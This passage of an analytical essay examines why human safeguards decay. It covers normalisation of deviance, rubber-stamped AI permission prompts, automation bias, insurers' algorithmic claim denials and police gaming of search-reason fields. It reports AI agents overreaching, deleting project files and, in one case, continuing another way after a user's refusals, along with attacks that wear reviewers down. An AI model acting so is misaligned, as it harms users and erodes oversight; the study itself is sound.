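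Keeping the formula simple and noting where it fails is more useful than adding a term for each of these motives. With enough terms, someone could explain any decision afterwards by choosing suitable values, and the model would no longer predict anything.

### How skipping becomes normal

The model treats p and H as fixed, but experience changes them. If one skipped check in 5,000 leads to harm that somebody notices, an operator who skips ten checks a day for 220 working days has about a 64% chance of finishing the year without seeing any harm. An operator who sees none could naturally conclude that the check was unnecessary. A team of ten doing the same would cause about four such cases a year, but each member might know of none.

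The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people gradually accept a departure from the standard because nothing bad seems to follow, and the accepted departure becomes the baseline for the next one. Her original case was the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters.

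*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) recounts the history of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had found erosion on the primary O-rings after 14 of the previous 24 missions. NASA classed the seals as a part whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. That should have held up launches, but managers repeatedly waived the constraint because earlier flights had succeeded. One manager said afterwards that the erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor warned that the seals might not work in the forecast cold, and managers asked them for proof. The engineers did not have enough because nobody had run the necessary low-temperature tests.

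NASA's waivers were authorised exceptions, so when an institution reviews its AI safeguards, even a record of properly approved waivers can show normalisation. Something similar happened later with the shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA downgraded the problem only months before foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

Scott Snook described a different process, practical drift, in his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Snook argued that each unit had slowly adapted the written procedures to suit its own work. The helicopters, for instance, were using a radio identification code that the fighters did not expect inside the no-fly zone. These local habits caused little trouble while the units worked separately.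 On the day of the accident, they had to rely on one another, and each assumed that the others were still following the original plan.

Practical drift can therefore happen when everybody behaves sensibly by local standards and nobody has become used to danger. The risk comes from the mismatch between what each group does and what the others assume it does. An office would have the same problem if caseworkers relied on supervisors to check an AI system's drafts while supervisors relied on caseworkers to do it.

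In a 1997 model by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, staff work within three boundaries. If they cross the first, the organisation loses too much money. If they cross the second, the workload becomes unacceptable, and if they cross the third, the work becomes unsafe. Pressure from managers to avoid financial failure and staff's own attempts to reduce effort both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. Staff may not know where that boundary is until they cross it.

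One of Rasmussen's main examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Rasmussen argued that the people responsible for things like the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable had each made adjustments that seemed reasonable, without seeing how they would combine. Sedlar and colleagues cite a similar pattern on the railways. Train drivers reported that they were more likely to take shortcuts when they were behind schedule, and over time they had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains move faster. On some journeys they drove under continuous cautionary signals, so they no longer learned much from a warning.

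In a 2003 study of American hospitals, Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson explained why an organisation may learn nothing from these adjustments. They watched nurses deal with missing supplies, wrong equipment and incomplete information. A nurse who ran out of clean linen would typically fetch some from another ward and carry on. The patient got a clean bed, but nobody told the people who could have fixed the supply, and the other ward might now run short. Nurses had little time to report such problems, and coping alone was considered part of being a good nurse.

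*Why digital health fails silently* describes the same effect in health software, where workarounds that hide a system's faults may become normal practice. In the imaginary team of ten above, managers would see four cases of harm a year if operators pooled their reports, but none if each operator quietly repaired the damage.

Habits also spread from person to person. *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* found that construction workers who saw colleagues commit more safety violations were more likely to commit them too. This could partly reflect shared conditions, since workers on a badly run site all face the same pressures. A new recruit who watches experienced staff skip a check can infer that skipping it rarely matters and that nobody gets into trouble for it, which lowers both p and q. Sedlar and colleagues also cite healthcare research in which organisations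 taught newcomers shortcuts that had already become normal.

Newcomers are often best placed to notice the problem, but only for a while. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study of hospitals, describes a clinician who found the process for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than at previous workplaces. The clinician said that people accept it after a short time there. An institution could ask new staff in their first few weeks what surprised them, before they adjust.

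### Why managers tolerate it

Managers often know about these habits. In the late 1940s, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied why, leading a research team at an American gypsum mine and factory. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a podcast page on Gouldner's 1954 book, summarises the three patterns he found. In a representative bureaucracy, managers and workers both consider a rule meaningful and support it. In a punishment-centred bureaucracy, one side forces the rule on the other. In a mock bureaucracy, neither side accepts or follows the rule, usually because somebody outside the workplace imposed it.

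Gouldner's best-known example of a mock rule was the factory's ban on smoking. The insurance company wanted it, and workers and managers ignored it except when the insurer's inspector visited. Nobody in the factory had a reason to enforce the ban, and objecting to it would only have caused trouble with the insurer. Some AI safeguards could become mock rules too. If a bank requires human sign-off only because a regulator expects it, the branch manager and the clerk may agree, without discussing it, that a quick click is enough.

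Managers can also benefit from a rule that people break. In *Crime and Punishment in the Factory*, Bensman and Gerver (1963) examined one forbidden practice in an aircraft factory. When misaligned parts kept a bolt from fitting its nut, a worker could cut new threads with a tool called a tap. This made the bolt fit but weakened the joint and hid the misalignment. The factory treated using a tap as a very serious offence and could fire a worker just for owning one. Yet taps were common, and foremen showed new workers how and when to use them.

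The tap let the factory meet its production targets, while the ban let it claim that it met its quality standards. Foremen therefore punished workers who used the tap carelessly or in front of an inspector, and overlooked those who used it discreetly. Bensman and Gerver concluded that people can break a rule without rejecting the organisation's aims, because they have several aims at once. An institution puts its supervisors in much the same position as the foremen when it demands a careful review of every AI output but sets a caseload that leaves no time for it.

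Overlooking some rule-breaking also gives managers power. Michel Anteby, a sociologist interviewed for Korn Ferry's *Eyes On You*, argues that managers who do this show respect for workers' skill. Workers who value this leniency then have a strong reason to keep the manager happy, since the manager can withdraw it.

But some managers don't welcome rule-breaking even when it is well meant. Gill cites research by Dahling and colleagues in which employees who broke rules to help the organisation, a colleague or a customer received lower performance ratings from both supervisors and co-workers. Gill's definition of rule-breaking doesn't cover rules that nobody enforces, so the studies in his review may offer little evidence about mock safeguards.

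### Testing the theories

Investigators developed several of these ideas by working backwards from a disaster. This makes the ideas persuasive but tests them only weakly, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find earlier warnings and broken rules. The same warnings and broken rules may have been present in hundreds of workplaces that had no accident and were never investigated.

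*When good workers ignore the rules* cites research by Helmreich and colleagues that found intentional non-compliance in nearly half of day-to-day operations, even in the most reliable organisations. An investigator would therefore often find that someone broke a rule before an accident, whether or not it played a part. The same research found that workers who intentionally broke rules were two to three times as likely to make unintentional errors, which suggests a connection with risk but does not establish that one caused the other.

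A useful theory has to rule something out. The tests below follow from the mechanisms described above.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | Skipping falls when a check becomes quicker or its alerts more accurate | Staff skip just as often after a large improvement |
| Normalisation of deviance | Skipping grows during long periods without visible harm | Rates stay flat for years although skipping saves time and nobody intervenes |
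| Practical drift | Failures occur where units depend on each other but rarely work together | Failures are just as common within a single close-knit unit |
| Boundary migration | Shortcuts increase as workload or cost pressure rises | Pressure rises sharply and practice does not change |
| Mock bureaucracy | Compliance rises around outside inspections and then drops | Local managers enforce the rule all year |

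Some evidence fits this explanation. In the Dutch barcode study, nurses with more patients used more workarounds, as Rasmussen would expect. Dillon and colleagues, cited by Sedlar and colleagues, found that reports of anomalies on shuttle missions declined over time before both disasters. Dillon's team thought NASA had probably become used to the anomalies rather than resolved them. Fewer reports could also mean fewer faults, so interpreting the trend requires separate evidence about the shuttles' condition.

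The painkiller alerts give a rare chance to check for drift in ordinary work. Doctors overrode 40% of them in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, and the differences between years were not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that staff inevitably pay less attention to a safeguard each year. It is not decisive, because many of the overrides may have been clinically justified, and an override log does not record how carefully doctors read the alerts they accepted.

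Reviews confirm that little of the research tests the theories directly. Of the 33 papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 21 used secondary data, and many of the rest were case studies. Their own model of how deviance becomes normal is also untested. They call for experiments that vary one condition at a time, such as whether a departure from procedure has bad consequences, and then measure what people do next.

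Surveys can partly predict who will break rules. In the 1990s, in *Bending The Rules*, Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues surveyed 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea oil and gas platforms to test two explanations for rule-breaking. Four factors together explained 64% of the variation. Workers broke more rules if they expected to have to bend them to get the work done, felt skilled enough to manage without them, saw opportunities for shortcuts, or had poorly planned work. A model based on supervision and punishment explained only 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total by five percentage points.

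This is a reason not to rely on q and F alone, but it does not show that penalties are useless. Hudson and colleagues suggest that supervision and good intentions made little difference because Shell's operations already had plenty of both. In a workplace where nobody checks anything, the first audits might have a large effect. Intentions may also matter more elsewhere. In *A mixed-methods strategy to analyse the dynamics of safety violations*, Tsang, Memon and Rowlinson (2025) found that intention had a significant effect in 365 survey responses from construction workers in Hong Kong.

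Surveys like these also cannot show whether the belief that rules have to be bent came before or after the rule-breaking. A worker who broke a rule last week may express that belief partly to justify it. An earlier offshore survey by Hudson's group found that 34% of respondents had not broken rules recently but would have had no great difficulty doing so. If the theory is right, these workers should start to break rules when their work becomes badly planned or the procedures become impractical. A better test would be to follow such a group for a year or two and see whether they do. For institutions that want an early warning now, Hudson and colleagues recommend asking staff whether they expect to have to break the rules rather than whether they intend to, since almost everyone will say they don't intend to.

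## Approving AI output or actions without checking them

Human sign-off and permission prompts both make an AI system wait for a person's approval. Both safeguards fail when operators approve requests without checking them. AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 AI agent products they examined.

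### How approval becomes a reflex

An agent reorganising a company's files often asks for permission, because neither it nor the software around it can reliably identify which commands will do damage. A single coding task can trigger dozens of permission prompts, according to Wang and colleagues. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so an operator who approves everything is nearly always right. Reading a prompt may not help much, since it typically shows the command and leaves the operator to work out the effect. Reading also delays the work, because the agent has to wait for approval.

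Suppose an operator gets 200 requests a day and needs 20 seconds to understand each one. Reading them all takes about 67 minutes, while clicking "approve" after two seconds on each takes less than seven minutes. The operator saves an hour a day, and on most days nothing goes wrong. Refusing a request takes even longer than reading it, because the operator then has to decide what the agent should do instead.

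Rubber-stamping also leaves a more complete record than many other workarounds. A nurse who skips a wristband scan leaves a gap in the data, but when an operator approves 200 requests without reading them, the event log shows 200 approvals, each with a name and a time.

Attackers could exploit the habit of approving AI output or actions without checking them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report known as the Singapore Consensus, cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

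### Anthropic's figures on permission prompts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed figures on how people respond to these prompts. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and by default it used to ask before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace this default with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the evidence for the change.

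Users approved 97% of permission prompts. They may still have been reading them, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, and Anthropic accepts that most of the commands probably were. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. A plan is a single document that arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy. Users may reject one simply because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger. It suggests that they engage more with a proposal they can understand and change.

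Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. (The shell is the text interface through which a program can control most of a computer.) Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an agent that can run any Python program can use one to delete files.

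A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes the many prompts that users had switched off.

### The planted-command study

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded test, in which a known bad case appears unannounced among ordinary ones. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

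Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier missed. Adding this kind of human review to the classifier would therefore have increased the number of blocked commands only slightly, from 937 to 943.

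The design has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake couldn't destroy their own files, and people may check more carefully when it could. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which probably made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session may also partly reflect a change in who was answering, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

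Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and it chose what to measure and publish. But human reviewers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and the artificial setting alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

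The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The planted-command study shows that few testers reviewed that carefully, but it does not show that a careful reviewer would do worse than the classifier.

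### Independent studies of permission prompts

Other researchers, without Anthropic's commercial interest, have found much the same habits. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them. The rest were demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

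Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, mostly by turning on a setting that lets the agent do anything. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run an ordinary setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. One user turned off a program's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

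Careful users would not have prevented all of these incidents. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, and the model's own mistakes contributed to 168. People also report disasters more often than uneventful use, so the reports show how review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent was supposed to save time but "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing and shipped it once it ran.

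People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Still, about 77% of practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Being selective in this way is sensible, but it depends on recognising a dangerous request at a glance, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do.

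One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. An operator who has had this experience has less reason to think that refusing is worth the effort.

The third study, Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better when they set the rules themselves. People from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a scripted, simulated day. The study took about 11 minutes on average, and the analysis covers 113 of the 121 people who completed it. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

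One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

| Permission design | Average prompts per person | Overreach approved when the user was asked | Overreach blocked overall |
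|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model screens actions first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which delayed the decision until the assistant made a request, and then they usually said yes. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. All three groups still rated their sense of control highly.

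The second and third groups saw far fewer prompts than the first but approved a larger share of the overreach, which also complicates the idea that fewer prompts lead to closer reading. Yan cannot say why this happened, but people who had already written rules may have felt protected by them. The simulation involved no real money or messages, and Yan recruited extra participants for the third group only, after the initial random assignment. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

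Still, the first group stopped 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. The two studies measured different things in different people, but the contrast fits the explanation for why sign-off fails, because Yan's participants saw only 18 requests and more than a third of them were overreach. Each prompt also described the action in plain language, with the recipient, data or amount.

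### Automation bias

Some reviewers do examine the output but approve it anyway, because they give the machine's answer more weight than the evidence in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events the aid didn't flag and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on those events.

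Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the inexperienced group and about 45% for the very experienced group.

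Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from accepting its errors either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those who received some deliberately flawed advice from a language model scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping can produce the same approval in the log, but they need different remedies. Reviewers who rubber-stamp cases without reading them may need fewer cases or more time. Automation bias affects reviewers who do read the case, but with the machine's answer already in mind, so it may help if they record their own judgement before seeing that answer.

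### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Reviewers in institutions often face a further pressure, because managers decide how many cases they must get through. A well-known example is the American health insurer Cigna. The ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a Cigna system called PxDx, which checked whether the company considered a test or procedure acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial.

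Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken them 5,000 hours instead of about 100. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials at once took ten seconds. Nobody can judge a patient's medical needs that quickly, so the doctors' signatures provided little medical review.

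Cigna disputes this account, describing PxDx as simple software that matches codes, without AI, to speed up payment for common procedures. It also says that the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care, although a patient may still have to pay the bill. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm". The case is therefore better evidence about human sign-off on automated decisions than about AI in particular, though a more sophisticated system would not give the doctor any more time.

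The patients' lawyers say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let other parts of the suit go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) named six patients, and two were still in the suit by August 2026.

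Neither side had won by then. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

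### Length-of-stay targets at UnitedHealth

A reviewer may also read a case, disagree with the machine and still have a strong reason to go along with it. In November 2023, Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need in a rehabilitation centre or nursing home. Managers told the staff who handled these cases to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

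For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's average, someone who gave one patient an extra week would have to make up for it by shortening other patients' stays. Staff formally kept their discretion, but the company measured them on how closely they agreed with the algorithm, so their agreement is weak evidence that the algorithm was right. An auditor who saw near-perfect agreement in the log might mistake it for accuracy.

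The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over its use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide that helps staff plan care, and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the case centres on the insurer's plan documents. These said that clinicians would make coverage decisions, a promise UnitedHealth broke if the families are right.

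The case is also some way from a verdict. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the families' demands for internal documents in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The judge granted, at least in part, six of the seven categories they had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the court reset the timetable for evidence and class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

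By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline for amendments (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). No court has yet tested the reports about staff targets at trial, so they still rest on STAT's interviews and documents.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

After examining 41 policies from around the world, Green (2022) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that if reviewers so often fail, requiring them may do little good and even cause harm. Some of the policies restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Nearly all were based on the assumption that people could oversee the algorithms effectively.

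Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. Experiments show that they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and to know when to override it. Green also argues that the promise of oversight legitimises tools that agencies might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate or biased, an agency can answer that a human makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker who signed off on its output, rather than on the people who bought or built it.

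Green therefore proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before it uses the algorithm. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. Green's argument was about governments, but it applies equally to private insurers and to newer laws that require human oversight, such as the EU AI Act.

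Wang and colleagues agree that oversight of AI agents currently works badly, but conclude that designers should improve it. They argue that only users know what they want, and that an AI model checking another model is vulnerable to some of the same attacks. They also found that none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge the user's intent. That finding soon became outdated, since Anthropic made its classifier the default for many users four months later. But even Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

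Evidence from real work is also more encouraging than some of the experiments. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers at an American child welfare agency where a technical fault had caused the risk-scoring tool to show some incorrect scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about each family and could notice when the score did not fit it. A Cigna doctor with ten seconds to submit 50 claims could not have done the same.

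The lawsuits suggest another reason to keep the requirement, which is that patients can try to enforce a promise of human review if the review never happened. In the UnitedHealth case, the families' contract argument depends on the statement that clinicians would decide. Green could answer that a lawsuit that takes more than three years to reach a verdict is a poor substitute for a working check and comes too late for the patients who have already died.

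Green does not say that human oversight can never work, and the researchers who defend it mostly concede that it often fails. The two sides disagree about what an institution should do in the meantime. Green's position is more persuasive for decisions such as denying care, where the person harmed did not choose the tool and an agency or insurer could test its reviewers before relying on them.

### When reviewers do catch errors

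Experiments since 2025 give some idea of what such a test would find. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, as the cost model in the previous section predicts. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. An institution could remove one reason to accept bad output by making rejection as easy as approval, for instance by letting reviewers send a case back without writing the correction.

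Approval also depends on the action requested. In Yan's study, people who reviewed each action individually let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, although nobody had asked for the call. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants stopped overreach much more often when they could see why it might hurt them, which an obscure shell command doesn't show.

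One response is to ask users to approve the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of files that the agent added, altered or deleted, and can discard the changes. Agents can inspect the results of each command, and in eight of 11 tests with hidden damage they noticed and reversed the damage themselves. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer decisions from the user, and agents completed as many tasks as before. Users could still accept the changes by reflex at the final review if the list is long and they are in a hurry. Discarding changes also cannot undo a password leak, so the system still asks before an agent reads sensitive files.

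In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that they often left users to choose between constant permission prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. A bank that reduces prompts by switching to an automatic reviewer may catch more dangerous actions but find it harder to explain to a customer why the system allowed one.

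Experienced users already seem to be shifting their attention. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research which found that these users approve more actions automatically than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. If the interruptions are well timed, this may be better supervision than clicking through every prompt. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of oversight, because an attentive supervisor and a careless one could both approve nearly everything.

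## Entering whatever the system will accept

AI systems and their safeguards depend on information that staff supply. A police officer types the reason for a search, and a caseworker answers the questions used to calculate a risk score. If the software checks only whether an entry is acceptable, staff can give a reason that is useless to an auditor, or choose the answers that produce the result they want. Both are forms of gaming and can leave a record that looks complete.

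### Free-text reasons in Flock's search form

Flock's search form originally had an open text box for the reason for a search, and police usually entered only a word or a few words, according to EFF. Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, told Wisconsin Examiner about a nationwide audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. In about 14.5% of them, some 1.65 million, police entered only the word "investigation". In another 22,743, they entered only dots. Dots are more obviously an evasion, but "investigation" was more than 70 times as common and is harder to object to because it may well be true.

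The Waukesha County Sheriff's Department logged more than 6,700 Flock searches between January 2024 and July 2025 with only "investigation", or a misspelling or abbreviation of it, as the reason. Staff also entered "f" 806 times and "hunt" 24 times. A spokesperson said that "investigation" covers everything from missing persons to homicides, and that department policy requires deputies to document their use of Flock in their reports. If they do, the log entry matters less, because the explanation is in the case file. But the case-number column was blank in the data the department released, so outsiders could not match searches to case files. The department said it had audited its own searches and had never disciplined or retrained anyone over Flock.

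In Norfolk, Virginia, police gave one of three stock reasons ("cj", "stolen" or "inv") for almost one in three of the 230,000 license plate reader searches they logged in two years. Nobody noticed an officer who kept entering "la la la la", according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The institute, a law firm, is suing the city over the cameras.

Outsiders uncovered most of this. Wisconsin Examiner obtained its data through open records requests, and the Institute for Justice got Norfolk's through its lawsuit. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, explains that when an officer searches nationwide, every agency whose cameras are included keeps a permanent copy of the stated reason. A records request to one police department can therefore reveal searches by many others. Reporters found thousands of searches this way with reasons such as "immigration", as well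 as a Texas officer's search for a woman who had had an abortion.

These discoveries also gave officers a reason to write less. In text messages that reporters obtained, one officer told colleagues about losing access to Flock after someone apparently entered "immigration" and drew "undue attention" to the account.

Logging a specific reason for a search can lead to embarrassing questions even when the search was lawful, and a department that writes "investigation" every time avoids them. In a later analysis, EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had logged more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district. Officers at 26 agencies had logged searches about noise. When EFF asked police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search marked "Employment Background", the chief blamed a "poor choice of words" and said the search concerned a possible breach of a protective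 order that had come to light during a background check.

### Blocked words and a menu of offences

Flock introduced a filter for forbidden search terms in June 2025. A month later it reached California, where it blocked searches whose stated reason mentioned immigration or reproductive healthcare, according to an email from Flock Safety (2026) to police there. Officers quickly realised that the filter would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason, according to ACLU (2026). Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had agreed a similar filter with Flock for his state, but in October 2025 he called the agreement "meaningless" because his office had found the filters easy to circumvent.

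Blocking words can also make the log less useful. Before the filter, an officer who gave "immigration" as the reason for a search left an entry that a reporter could find. Afterwards, the officer might abandon the search or enter another reason. Either way, fewer searches would be marked "immigration", so a city could not tell from the log whether the filter had prevented searches or only changed their labels.

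In July 2025, Flock also gave departments the option to require a case number. The ACLU warned that officers could fake the number or enter it wrongly. As a precedent, it cited reports from civil rights lawyers that police sometimes give body-camera footage the wrong case number so that it gets lost in the system.

By December 2025, officers in California had to choose an offence type from a drop-down menu before they could search Flock's system. Flock said that this would make audit reports clearer, and the menu does stop officers from entering dots or nonsense. The ACLU objects that it gives police a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, accurate or not. The ACLU gives no count of false choices, and nobody could count them from the menu entries alone, because an officer who picks "stolen vehicle" to look up a neighbour leaves the same entry as one looking for a stolen car. If a department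 judged its log by the number of meaningless reasons, the problem would seem to disappear even if officers were no more truthful than before.

### The mandatory case code and audit tool

Flock announced its largest changes on 13 August 2026, after dozens of cities and agencies had dropped its cameras. Langley (2026) described the changes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. By the end of 2026, every police customer must require a case code for each search and use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags abnormal activity for an administrator to review. Officers can bypass the code in an emergency, but the system will flag every such search. It will also suspend any user whose activity meets set criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator has investigated.

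Langley, Flock's chief executive, argues that both measures have worked where departments chose to use them. He calls the results of the optional case code "promising" but gives no figures. More than a third of customers had adopted Audit Assistance within 16 weeks, and he links its reviews to the arrests of several officers. Some departments support this account. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of misusing the system and said they had learned of the misuse through Flock's voluntary audit function. The sheriff of Bibb County, also in Georgia, credited Audit Assistance with exposing three former deputies (Kantra, 2026).

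A case code has an advantage over a menu choice because an auditor can compare it with the department's own records to check whether the case exists, whether the officer worked on it and whether the plate is connected to it. An officer who enters the code of an unrelated case would pass the first check but probably fail the third. Audit Assistance also looks for inconsistencies, such as an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. The emergency bypass is a likely weak point, because flagging those searches protects nobody if administrators clear them without reading them.

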